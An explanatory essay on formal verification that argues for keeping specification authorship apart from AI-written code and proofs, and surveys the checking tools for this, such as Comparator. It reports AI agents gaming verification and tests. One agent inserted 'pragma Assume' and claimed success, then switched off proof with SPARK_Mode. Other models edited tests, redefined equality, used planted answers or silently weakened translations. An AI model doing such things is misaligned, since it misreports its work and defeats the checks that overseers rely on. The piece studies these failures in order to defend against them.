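# Separating Specification Authorship from AI-Written Implementation and Proof

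## What a verified program consists of, and who can write each part

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as a written specification requires. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test runs the program on one input at a time. The basic methods date from the 1960s, but few programmers adopted them. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the fact that proving a program correct took far more human work than writing it. AI systems now do much of that work, which shifts attention to the specification, because someone has to write it and it limits how useful the proof can be.

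A verified program has three written parts, and each can have a different author. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The implementation is the executable program meant to satisfy the specification. The proof is an argument that the implementation satisfies the specification, and the person or AI that constructs it is the proof engineer. A verifier, an ordinary program with no AI in it, then accepts or rejects the proof.

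### A function that returns the largest element

The specification of a function that returns the largest integer in a list has a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, here that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is what the program must guarantee about its output, here that the result *m* is at least as large as every element of the list *a* and is itself an element of *a*.

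Together the halves allow exactly one answer. If two numbers *m* and *m′* both satisfy them, then *m* ≥ *m′* because *m′* is in the list, and *m′* ≥ *m* because *m* is in the list, so they are equal. The precondition is also needed, because an empty list has no element for *m* to equal, so no program could meet the postcondition on it.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, all three parts fit in one short file:

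```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that Dafny needs from the proof engineer. They describe what stays true each time round the loop: after the program has examined the first *k* elements, *m* is at least as large as all of them and is one of them. This holds at the start, when *k* is 1 and *m* is the first element. If it holds for *k* elements, it holds for *k* + 1, because the program either keeps *m*, when the next element is no larger,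 or replaces it with that element, which is then larger than everything before it. When the loop ends, *k* equals the length of the list, so the invariant implies the postcondition. Everything else in the file is the implementation.

Dafny also checks that the loop finishes, which the classical definition of correctness does not require. The course chapter *Hoare Logic, Part I* defines a "Hoare triple" {P} c {Q} to mean that if the program c starts in a state where P holds and eventually stops, then Q holds at the end. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every such triple.

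Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, arranges these parts differently. The conditions form a theorem, and the proof follows as separate text. Bursuc and colleagues also include the context, which is the set of definitions that the specification refers to. The context is easy to overlook, but changing it can change what the specification means. If somebody redefined "is an element of" so that it always held, the second `ensures` line would look the same but require nothing.

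### Weaker specifications and the programs they admit

Suppose the specification's author forgets the second half of the postcondition. A program that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values then passes, because no element can exceed that sum. If the author forgets the first half instead, a program that returns the first element passes. The verifier correctly accepts both programs, because each meets the specification it was checked against. The results for the list 2, 7, −4 are as follows.

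| Program | Result on 2, 7, −4 | At least every element? | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop in the listing above | 7 | yes | yes |
| Sum of absolute values | 13 | yes | no |
| First element | 2 | no | yes |
| Always zero | 0 | no | no |

Logical implication puts such conditions in order. One condition is weaker than another if it holds wherever the other holds, but not the reverse. The full postcondition implies each of its halves, so each half is weaker than the whole. Neither half implies the other, as the second and third programs show. The course chapter *Hoare Logic, Part 1.1* defines the condition "true" as one that holds in every state. Every condition implies it, so it is the weakest postcondition, and even the program that always returns zero satisfies it.

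Weakening a specification means replacing it with one that more programs satisfy. One way is to loosen the postcondition. Bursuc and colleagues list the crudest form, changing the postcondition to `ensures true`, among the tricks a language model might use to get past a proof checker. A less conspicuous way is to narrow the precondition. If the `requires` line allowed only lists of length one, the program that returns the first element would meet the full postcondition.

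At the extreme, this produces a vacuous specification, one that any program satisfies or whose assumptions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) relays an example from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never hold and the false claim becomes provable.

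Specifications of real software have the same parts as the toy example. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 reported issues in widely used Python projects. One concerns matplotlib, a plotting library, which cut off part of certain histograms because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point on each of its four sides. The first requirement rules out a box around a single point, and the second rules out a box a thousand times too large, which would shrink the histogram to a speck. For an empty set of points, the specification defines a special result instead of forbidding the case with a precondition. Both are common ways to handle empty input.

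### Why the author of a proof needs no trust

The verifier's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. From the Dafny file above, the verifier derives several logical statements to check: that the invariants hold before the loop, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. Suppose a careless or dishonest proof engineer claimed as an invariant that *m* is at least as large as every element of the whole list. The first statement would fail, because *m* starts as only the first element, and the verifier would reject the file. Finding a good invariant can take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, and a bad proof gets the file rejected instead of giving the user a wrong program.

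George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a security mechanism built on this asymmetry. A host computer publishes a safety policy for code from strangers. A stranger supplies machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The host checks the proof once, then runs the code at full speed without further checks. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the code is still safe. Safety depends only on the host's own short checking program and the soundness of its policy.

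Necula's worked example also shows how little a policy may cover. A hand-optimised routine adds up the integers in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would have met it. That was enough for the policy's purpose, which was to protect the host's memory, but a reader who heard only that the routine "was proved" could easily think it had been proved to add correctly.

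The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the verifier, the definitions in the context and the model of the machine. In the sum of absolute values example, the model may not match the machine, because Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while many processors store an integer in 32 bits and wrap round when a result is too large. On such a machine, two elements of 2,000,000,000 each add up to −294,967,296, which is smaller than either, so the proof that the sum is an upper bound no longer describes the program that runs. Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, deliberately accept a gap of this kind. Their tool translates Rust programs into Lean and replaces the machine's rounded decimal numbers with exact rational or real ones. This makes the proofs manageable, but they cover an idealised computation without rounding errors.

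A mechanical translator at least makes the same substitution every time. An AI that writes the model itself can depart from the code entirely. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep copies on several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the Raft paper, and this model passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd.

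The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks and recommends the strictest checking procedure for both. Even that procedure rests on assumptions, including that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the proof checkers, and that the statement of the theorem contains no human error.

### Verification and validation

That last assumption differs in kind from the others. Engineers use "verification" for checking whether the program meets the specification, and "validation" for checking whether the specification matches what people wanted. A verifier can do only the first, because what people wanted is not written in a formal language. If it were, that text would be another specification, and someone would still have to check whether it matched what people wanted.

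The largest-element function can fail validation even with its full postcondition. If the integers are deviations from a target temperature, the person who asked for "the largest" may have meant the one furthest from the target. On the list 2, 7, −9, the verified program returns 7, but that person needed −9. The proof is valid, but the specification describes a different function from the one the person wanted.

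More often, the specification is missing a condition. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Cai, 2026) looks at C programs that an AI generates along with their specifications, and points out that a mistake can surface in two ways. The verifier may reject the result, which somebody will notice, or it may accept the result against a specification too weak to capture the requirement, which looks the same as success. Ma and colleagues put their specifications through a long series of automatic tests and attempted refutations, but still concede that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed only in ordinary language. Because validation can provide evidence that a specification is right but cannot prove it, it matters whose judgement the specification rests on.

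### Four ways to divide the work

AI can now produce any of the three written parts. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Li and Wang asked coding agents to prove that 159 existing Rust programs met human-written specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0 per cent of them, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 on 3.8 per cent. Claude also took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

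The remaining choice is therefore the specification owner, the person, team or system with sole authority to write, approve and change the specification. There are four main arrangements.

One AI can write the specification, the implementation and the proof from a request in ordinary language. Ma and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 on their 500 issues. Without a specification, the model's fixes passed the projects' hidden tests in 85.0 per cent of cases. When the model also had to write a specification and verify its code against it, the rate was about the same, between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent depending on the verifier. When the researchers gave it a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent. An AI had written the correct specifications too, with access to the known fix and the hidden tests, so the comparison measures the value of a correct specification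 rather than of a human author. When an AI wrote specifications without those aids, a panel of AI auditors passed only 56 per cent of them. The others usually failed because they left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

In the second arrangement, an AI drafts the specification and a person approves it. mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an essay on code review, describes this as two loops. In one, a person comments on the draft specification until it matches their intention. In the other, a verifier reports errors in the implementation until it matches the specification. The essay's author had Claude write a fast routine for raising numbers to a power in SPARK, a language with its own verifier. The job took about an hour, and a reviewer had to read only about a quarter of the code. The author could read SPARK well enough to judge that part, but would have needed several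 hours to write a verified version. Approving a draft this way takes little effort, but it relies on the reader to notice omissions, and a missing `ensures` line, unlike a wrong one, isn't on the page to be questioned.

A person can instead write the specification and leave the rest to the AI. Bursuc and colleagues call the AI's part "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a loose description in ordinary language. The training method in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) enforces the same division by requiring the model to fill in the code and proof and return the specification unchanged. This prevents tampering but doesn't improve a poor specification. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from a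 different language. For weak specifications in Dafny, the models had returned trivial programs, which the researchers counted as correct.

Finally, two or more people, teams or AI systems can each write a specification from the same request without seeing the others' text. For the largest element, one might write the two-part postcondition above, and another might require that the result equal the last element of the list after sorting it in ascending order. These specifications are worded differently but admit exactly the same programs, and a verifier can check a proof that they do. If one author had left out the requirement that the result be in the list, the proof would fail. The result 13 for the list 2, 7, −4 would be a counterexample, because only the incomplete specification allows it. The method cannot find an omission that every author makes.

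## The argument that one system should not write both the specification and the proof

Giving one AI the whole job is the simplest of these arrangements, and people already work this way. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a ten-step workflow in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, develops the specification of a published algorithm, writes the implementation, designs the loop invariants and constructs the proof. The argument against the practice has four premises:

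1. A proof certifies only that a program conforms to the stated specification.
2. When training or instructions push an AI system to obtain the verifier's acceptance, it takes the cheapest route there.
3. Weakening the specification is often cheaper than proving a strong one.
4. Giving the specification to another party closes that route.

The first is close to a definition. The others are claims about how AI systems behave and what separation achieves, and the second and fourth need qualifying to fit the evidence.

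### Security software from agents that wrote their own contracts

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports how a version of this practice worked on a large scale. Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had coding agents write cryptographic routines, a messaging client, and the protocols behind secure web connections, private networks and remote logins, all in Ada and its verifiable subset SPARK. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp switched mainly to save money and noticed no change in quality. The agents wrote the code, the proofs and the contracts (SPARK's name for preconditions and postconditions). A human supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

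SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, splits a proof into separate statements called proof obligations. It proved 49,280 of them for about 78,000 lines of code. About 5,000 of these belong to a hash map whose code and contracts a person had written, and the agents produced the rest.

Three of the components, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and a prototype of SSH, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees in total. ML-KEM and FrodoKEM are key-exchange schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, and SSH is the protocol for logging in to remote machines. FrodoKEM took six hours of supervision, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation. The ratio is about 40 to 1, or 20 to 1 if it includes the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp offers this single comparison only as an illustration.

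The proofs for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-agreement routine show that the code computes the intended function, but those for every quantum-resistant scheme and every protocol show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array.

During the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some of its obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the verifier take a fact for granted, and reported success. GNATprove had then checked only that the required result follows from the assumed fact, which establishes nothing about the result if that fact is false. Philipp caught this in review and added a rule against it to the agents' instruction file. The agent then bypassed proof in another way, by marking many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which exempts them from proof. Banning this exemption outright was not practical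 because some code, such as code that handles network connections, legitimately needs it.

All the proofs missed two other faults. One was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, which packs a message into a list of numbers. The number of bits that go into each number depends on the version of FrodoKEM, but the encoder always packed two, which is right only for the smallest version. It passed the official tests for that version, and only the test data for the larger versions exposed the error.

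In SSH, the agent put two fields in the wrong order. The standard derives each session key as HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id), where K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange and X is a letter that identifies the key. The agent placed X before H. The connection still seemed to open normally, because the opening steps use H but none of the derived keys. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

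The assumption in ML-KEM was an evasion, but the encoder and the swapped fields were mistakes. The agent gained nothing from either mistake, since GNATprove would have accepted correct code just as readily. Removing every incentive to cheat would therefore have left both in place. Human review of the contracts missed them, and they were exposed only by official test data and OpenSSH, which both came from people who had read the standards separately from the agent.

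### How little acceptance can certify

Wrong specifications also occur in systems that people regard as finished. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that an earlier tool found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

Even without a postcondition, Dafny checks that a program stops and stays within the bounds of its lists. The language's designers chose those checks, so an agent can't loosen them by writing a weak postcondition, and Philipp's proofs about run-time errors are valuable for that reason. But such proofs don't show that the program's answer is right, which is what most people take "verified" to mean.

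Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often verified programs written by a language model include a specification of what they should do. They reproduced an earlier pipeline in which a model solves a problem in Dafny and a compiler translates the solution into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran it ten times on each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples. Of those, 5.3 per cent had any postcondition at all, and 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. The last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent on two other problem sets.

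Claude was following the prompt's worked example, so this does not show a model avoiding hard work. The example had a list of expected outputs instead of a postcondition, and Dafny assumes those outputs during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the acceptance rate as a measure, not the pipeline, which did what its designers intended.

Their own check also makes errors in both directions. It rejects a meaningful postcondition written inline, such as one requiring the result to equal twice the input, because the postcondition names nothing in the specification file. It accepts a named predicate that is always true. The 1.9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many specifications were meaningful. The 94.7 per cent with no postcondition is easier to interpret, because for those samples Dafny proved nothing general about the answer.

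### Whether AI systems take the cheapest route

Most of the evidence on this comes from tests, an acceptance standard that a coding agent can often tamper with. The suspected cause of this tampering is usually reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

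Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written description and pass. In some cases, for instance, they changed an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, and counted any pass as cheating. On tasks drawn from real bug reports, with one altered answer each, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48 and OpenAI's o3 in 39. On short self-contained exercises, GPT-5's rate was only 2.9 per cent.

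Some models edited the tests. Others recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different result for the same input on the second call.

Newer models still cheat on coding problems. *Section 4a*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a cheating rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent with a prompt against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45 per cent without the prompt and 37.5 per cent with it.

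Impossible tasks may exaggerate the problem, however. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model faced with contradictory tests may decide that the assignment is broken and openly repair it. The benchmark's own tasks look feasible, imply that the agent should work honestly, and contain a planted shortcut, such as a file with the answers. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rate ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47 per cent.

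The category closest to proof work asked agents to prove an open conjecture independently while someone else's claimed proof was within reach. Even Claude Opus 5.5 turned to the planted proof in 62 per cent of those attempts, although it never took the shortcut in software engineering.

The figures are much lower in ordinary work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts "unearned passes" on standard tests of coding agents. On one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex had 29 in 104 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra had 4 in 96 and Claude Fable 5.1 had none in 36. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task, not for any goal of its own.

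These studies count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both took shortcuts in nearly half of the CheatBench tasks and rarely or never on SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the situation matters as much as the model. Forbidding shortcuts is not always enough to prevent them. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, gave them internet access, and explicitly banned cheating. For the three stronger models, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20 and 36 per cent of the tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code.

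Prompt wording can still make a large difference. When Zhong and colleagues told models only to implement the description and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 per cent of a set of short exercises with contradictory tests. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain any flaw they found, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

Many AI systems do honest work when it succeeds, and some take a shortcut when it fails or looks likely to, so it is too strong to say that AI systems take the easiest route as a rule. Even this tendency is enough to cause trouble in verification, where honest work often fails. Even Claude Opus 5.5 left about a quarter of Li and Wang's Rust programs unproved, and the ML-KEM agent used `pragma Assume` only after its proofs had failed.

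### The price of a strong specification

In logic, a weaker specification is never harder to meet. If every program that satisfies specification S also satisfies W, then a program and proof for S also work for W once the proof engineer adds a proof that S implies W. The reverse does not hold. If someone replaces the postcondition of the largest-element function with `true`, the proof engineer can delete the loop and both invariants about *m*, return zero, and still meet the specification.

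This considers only the effort the proof takes. An obviously empty postcondition may also be rejected if anyone reads it, so an agent that expects a careful reader might do better overall with an honest specification. Weakening the specification benefits the agent most when nobody reviews it or when the defect is hard to see.

One such defect is a specification that copies the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked three language models to write specifications for 500 correct C programs from programming contests. The models worked from the code alone, the requirement and the code, or the requirement and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). The table shows the share of specifications that the verifier proved across all three models.

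| Programs | Code alone | Requirement and code | Requirement and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.7% | 18.5% | 9.3% |
| No branches or loops | 61.1% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Branches, no loops | 61.6% | 54.2% | 31.6% |
| Single loops | 17.6% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| Nested loops | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0% |

Reading the requirement made success less likely, even though every program was correct. A task about counting the cells in a diamond shows why. The diamond starts as one cell and grows at each step by every cell that touches its sides. The requirement defines the count step by step: r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1). The program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, the formula you get by adding up those steps.

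Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that repeated the code's formula, and the verifier proved it at once. Given the requirement as well, it specified the step-by-step rule, which matches the task more closely. But the proof then needed an induction showing that the rule and the formula agree, which the automatic solvers could not find. The copied postcondition is strong, in that it allows exactly one result for each n, but it would have been just as easy to prove if the formula had been wrong.

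Wang and colleagues also gave the models 903 incorrect programs together with their requirements, without saying that the programs were wrong. The verifier accepted the program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts. The researchers classified 74 of the accepted specifications as too weak to expose the bug and the other 111 as following the code's wrong behaviour. The classification relies on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact split is uncertain.

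This set-up did not reward acceptance, so an author who can see the code can drift towards it without any motive to cheat. Feedback from the verifier also did not reliably make the specifications less faithful. When the models could revise their specifications over several rounds, with another AI judging whether each one matched the requirement, the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 680 to 799. GPT-5.5 was the exception, and its count fell from 256 to 251.

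The right-hand column of the table shows that an author who never sees the code produced the fewest provable specifications. This is weaker evidence against separation than it looks, because Wang and colleagues asked for loop invariants as part of the specification, and nobody can write invariants for a loop they have not seen. If the work were divided, the proof engineer would write them. But the rate also fell by half for programs with branches and no loops, so invariants don't explain the whole gap. A specification owner who works only from the requirement may well make the proof engineer's job harder.

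### What a separate owner prevents

An AI cannot get its work accepted by rewriting the postcondition if someone else wrote the specification and a check confirms that the text has not changed. *DafnyPro* (2026), for example, strips out a model's proof annotations and compares what remains with the original program.

Zhong and colleagues tried a similar separation by restricting models' access to tests. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 because it cheated mainly in that way. Models could still recognise test inputs or redefine equality. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

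When a proof has to cover every input, a program cannot pass by recognising a few of them. But changing the definitions that a specification relies on corresponds to redefining equality, so the owner has to control those definitions as well as the postcondition. The owner also cannot hide the specification from the proof engineer, who has to read it to prove anything about it and can therefore see any gap in it.

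An AI can evade verification without changing the specification. The ML-KEM agent put its unproved assumption in the implementation, so it could have done the same even if a person had written and locked the contracts. Dafny has similar features that let a program declare a fact as an axiom or switch off verification for part of the code. Separating authorship therefore also requires a rule about what may appear in the code and the proof, and Philipp's trouble with `SPARK_Mode => Off` suggests that such a rule can be awkward to write.

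It also helps to give the proof engineer a way to admit failure instead of cheating. Zhong and colleagues let models request human help when they found an error in a task. On tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In verification, such a request would go to the specification owner. If the owner answers every request by relaxing the specification, the agent can still weaken it, only more slowly.

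It is harder to say how separate the other party has to be. Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter pipeline of their own, in which separate agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, write the specification, write the implementation and attempt the proof. The pipeline rejects any component that lacks a postcondition referring to the specification file.

The researchers translated the verified programs into Rust and ran tests that the agents had not seen. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to a set of short exercises, 124 (11.5 per cent) failed, as did 229 of 1,545 solutions to contest problems (14.8 per cent). A weak specification is one possible cause, but a fault in the translation, the test software or the tests could produce the same failures.

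Of the 1,316 contest solutions that passed the tests, only 535 also passed a stricter set of checks, which included whether the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Splitting the work between copies of one model still left many poor specifications. We don't know how many poor specifications the split prevented, because the experiment had no version in which a single agent wrote everything.

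A separate AI that owns the specification may still have the incentive from its training. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) studied eight AI systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean. These systems write only the formal statement, and a separate prover searches for the proof. The researchers took 12,784 steps from human-checked solutions and automatically altered each one to make it false. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false statement. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" that step.

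The false claim about 3^x = 5, which Tolmach and Klaus relay, is one of these altered steps. Kimina, a specialised translator, made x a real number when it translated the original step, which had the correct value. It made x a natural number only when it translated the false version, and this made the false claim provable.

All four specialised translators silently corrected many steps. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also made silent corrections most often. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training, because developers tune such systems to produce provable Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made silent corrections less often. Kimina made them even though it had no proof of its own to finish, so giving the proof to a different system does not help if training has already biased the specification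 writer towards provable statements.

### Incentive, incompetence and omission

A specification can be too weak because its author gains from the weakness, misstates the requirement, or fails to think of a necessary condition. These causes need different remedies, and the four premises concern only the first cause.

Separation addresses incentives because a specification owner whose success does not depend on the verifier's acceptance has no reason to make acceptance easy. Whether a human owner has this independence depends on deadlines and who is paying, while for an AI owner it depends on training as well as current instructions.

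Separation guards against incompetence only to the extent that it adds a second reading of the requirement. If someone had written the FrodoKEM encoder's contract from the standard, with the right number of bits for each version, the agent's code would have failed its proof, but it would have passed if that person had made the agent's mistake of assuming two bits throughout. An owner who writes the specification before seeing any code cannot copy the code's bugs into it, as the models in Wang and colleagues' study sometimes did. But people make their own mistakes in specifications, and a person who knows the specification language less well than the AI could write a worse one.

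Of the three, omission is the hardest for separation to prevent. A misstated condition may conflict with a correct program and cause a failed proof, which prompts somebody to look, but a missing condition creates no such conflict. No contract in the SSH prototype mentioned the order of the fields, so the verifier did not check it, and the result would have been the same if a separate owner had left out that condition. The missing postconditions in the HumanEval experiment were also omissions, and they began with people, because the worked example in the prompt had no postconditions and Claude followed it.

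For cases like SSH, Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test data. The people who decided the order of the fields would then also state it in a form that a verifier can check, so if an agent swapped two fields, the proof would fail.

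## How tools keep a specification fixed while an AI works

The simplest way to keep an AI from changing a specification is to tell it not to, but it can still do so by mistake. In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to implement given specifications in Dafny. When a specification contained several functions, even leading models had trouble returning only the code and the proof, so the researchers let the models repeat the specification and checked it against the original.

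A check like this works whether or not the AI cooperates, provided that the AI can't influence it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. They protected the check by using two containers, which are isolated software environments. The AI worked in one, where it could run any command and alter any file. The other held a clean copy of Lean and the trusted statement of the conjecture. Only the AI's Lean source text passed from the first to the second, so damage to its own copies of Lean or the statement could not affect the verdict. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3 per cent of the conjectures and the other systems none.

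In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into Lean, the agent likewise gets a disposable copy of the whole workspace and can read the trusted statements and build settings. The graders take only the agent's proof files.

### What a statement depends on

Comparing only a theorem's text would miss changes to definitions, imported libraries or notation. The value of the proof also depends on which axioms it uses and how Lean built the file. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, explains that Lean lets users add their own syntax, proof methods, axioms and compile-time programs. Any of these can let a file compile without proving the intended statement.

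The Lean reference manual lists checks for Lean proofs from the least to the most strict. A double blue tick in the editor means that the kernel, the small program at Lean's core that checks proofs, has accepted the theorem's proof. The tick appears even if the proof relies on an unfinished theorem elsewhere. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps, because Lean records each one as an axiom. lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some bugs and simple deceptions. None of these three checks compares the theorem with a separate record of what it was supposed to state.

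Changing the version of a library can also change what a specification means. *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark from the organisation that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), fixes the exact version of Lean and of every library that a problem uses. It supports several sets of versions. Automatic tests check that each statement compiles under every set it is meant for, but not that it means the same thing under each.

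### Comparator, step by step

The strictest check in the manual is a tool called *Comparator*, which the Lean FRO also develops. The specification owner writes a challenge file containing the theorem and any definitions it needs, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` wherever the AI has to supply something. For the largest-element function, it could look like this:

```
def largest (a : List Int) : Int := sorry

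theorem largest_spec (a : List Int) (h : a ≠ []) :
    (∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a) ∧ largest a ∈ a := sorry
```

The first `sorry` stands for the missing program and the second for the missing proof. The condition `a ≠ []` is the precondition, and the last line is the postcondition. The AI returns a solution file that repeats both declarations with real contents. A configuration file, also under the owner's control, lists the theorems to check, the definitions the AI must supply and the axioms it may use. Comparator then works as follows:

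1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled challenge to a simpler data format.
3. Comparator repeats the build and the export for the solution.
4. It compares every declaration that the theorem's statement uses, directly or indirectly. In the example these include the definitions of lists, integers, "at most" and "is an element of", so a solution that redefined membership would fail.
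5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which are normally Lean's three standard ones. A leftover `sorry` fails here, because it counts as an extra axiom.
6. It replays the solution in the kernel, which checks the declarations again without relying on the earlier build.

The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. The export keeps Comparator from loading a compiled file that an attacker may have built to interfere with it. Henrik Böving, who developed the tool, described the design in the forum thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). At the time, the core comparison took only 176 lines of code and required the two statements to match in form. A solution that proves an equivalent but differently worded theorem therefore fails.

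If Comparator accepts a solution, the listed theorems have the same statements as in the challenge, their proofs use only permitted axioms, and the kernel has accepted them. This guarantee depends on the owner trusting the challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings. The sandbox must also be secure, and Comparator must not run with administrator privileges. The solution must not have been compiled in the same place beforehand, because compiling it could have changed the challenge.

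The last condition troubled Boris Alexeev, who uses AI on Erdős problems and compiles unfinished solutions for long periods. In a later thread, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Jason Rute replied that people can compile as often as they like if the challenge stays somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine. Adamczewski and Bloom follow the same principle by using two containers.

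The guarantee also requires a correct kernel, and Lean's has had bugs. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describe one that could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, even under Comparator. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list fixes for five bugs of this general kind. Two of them, including the one just described, affected Comparator's users. According to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug of this kind that did not affect Comparator.

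The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. The manual recommends this for any solution that may be malicious, and Lean Eval always requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the July bug, but the Lean Language Reference records another bogus proof that both kernels accepted. Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong evidence but not a guarantee.

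### Faster and simpler checkers

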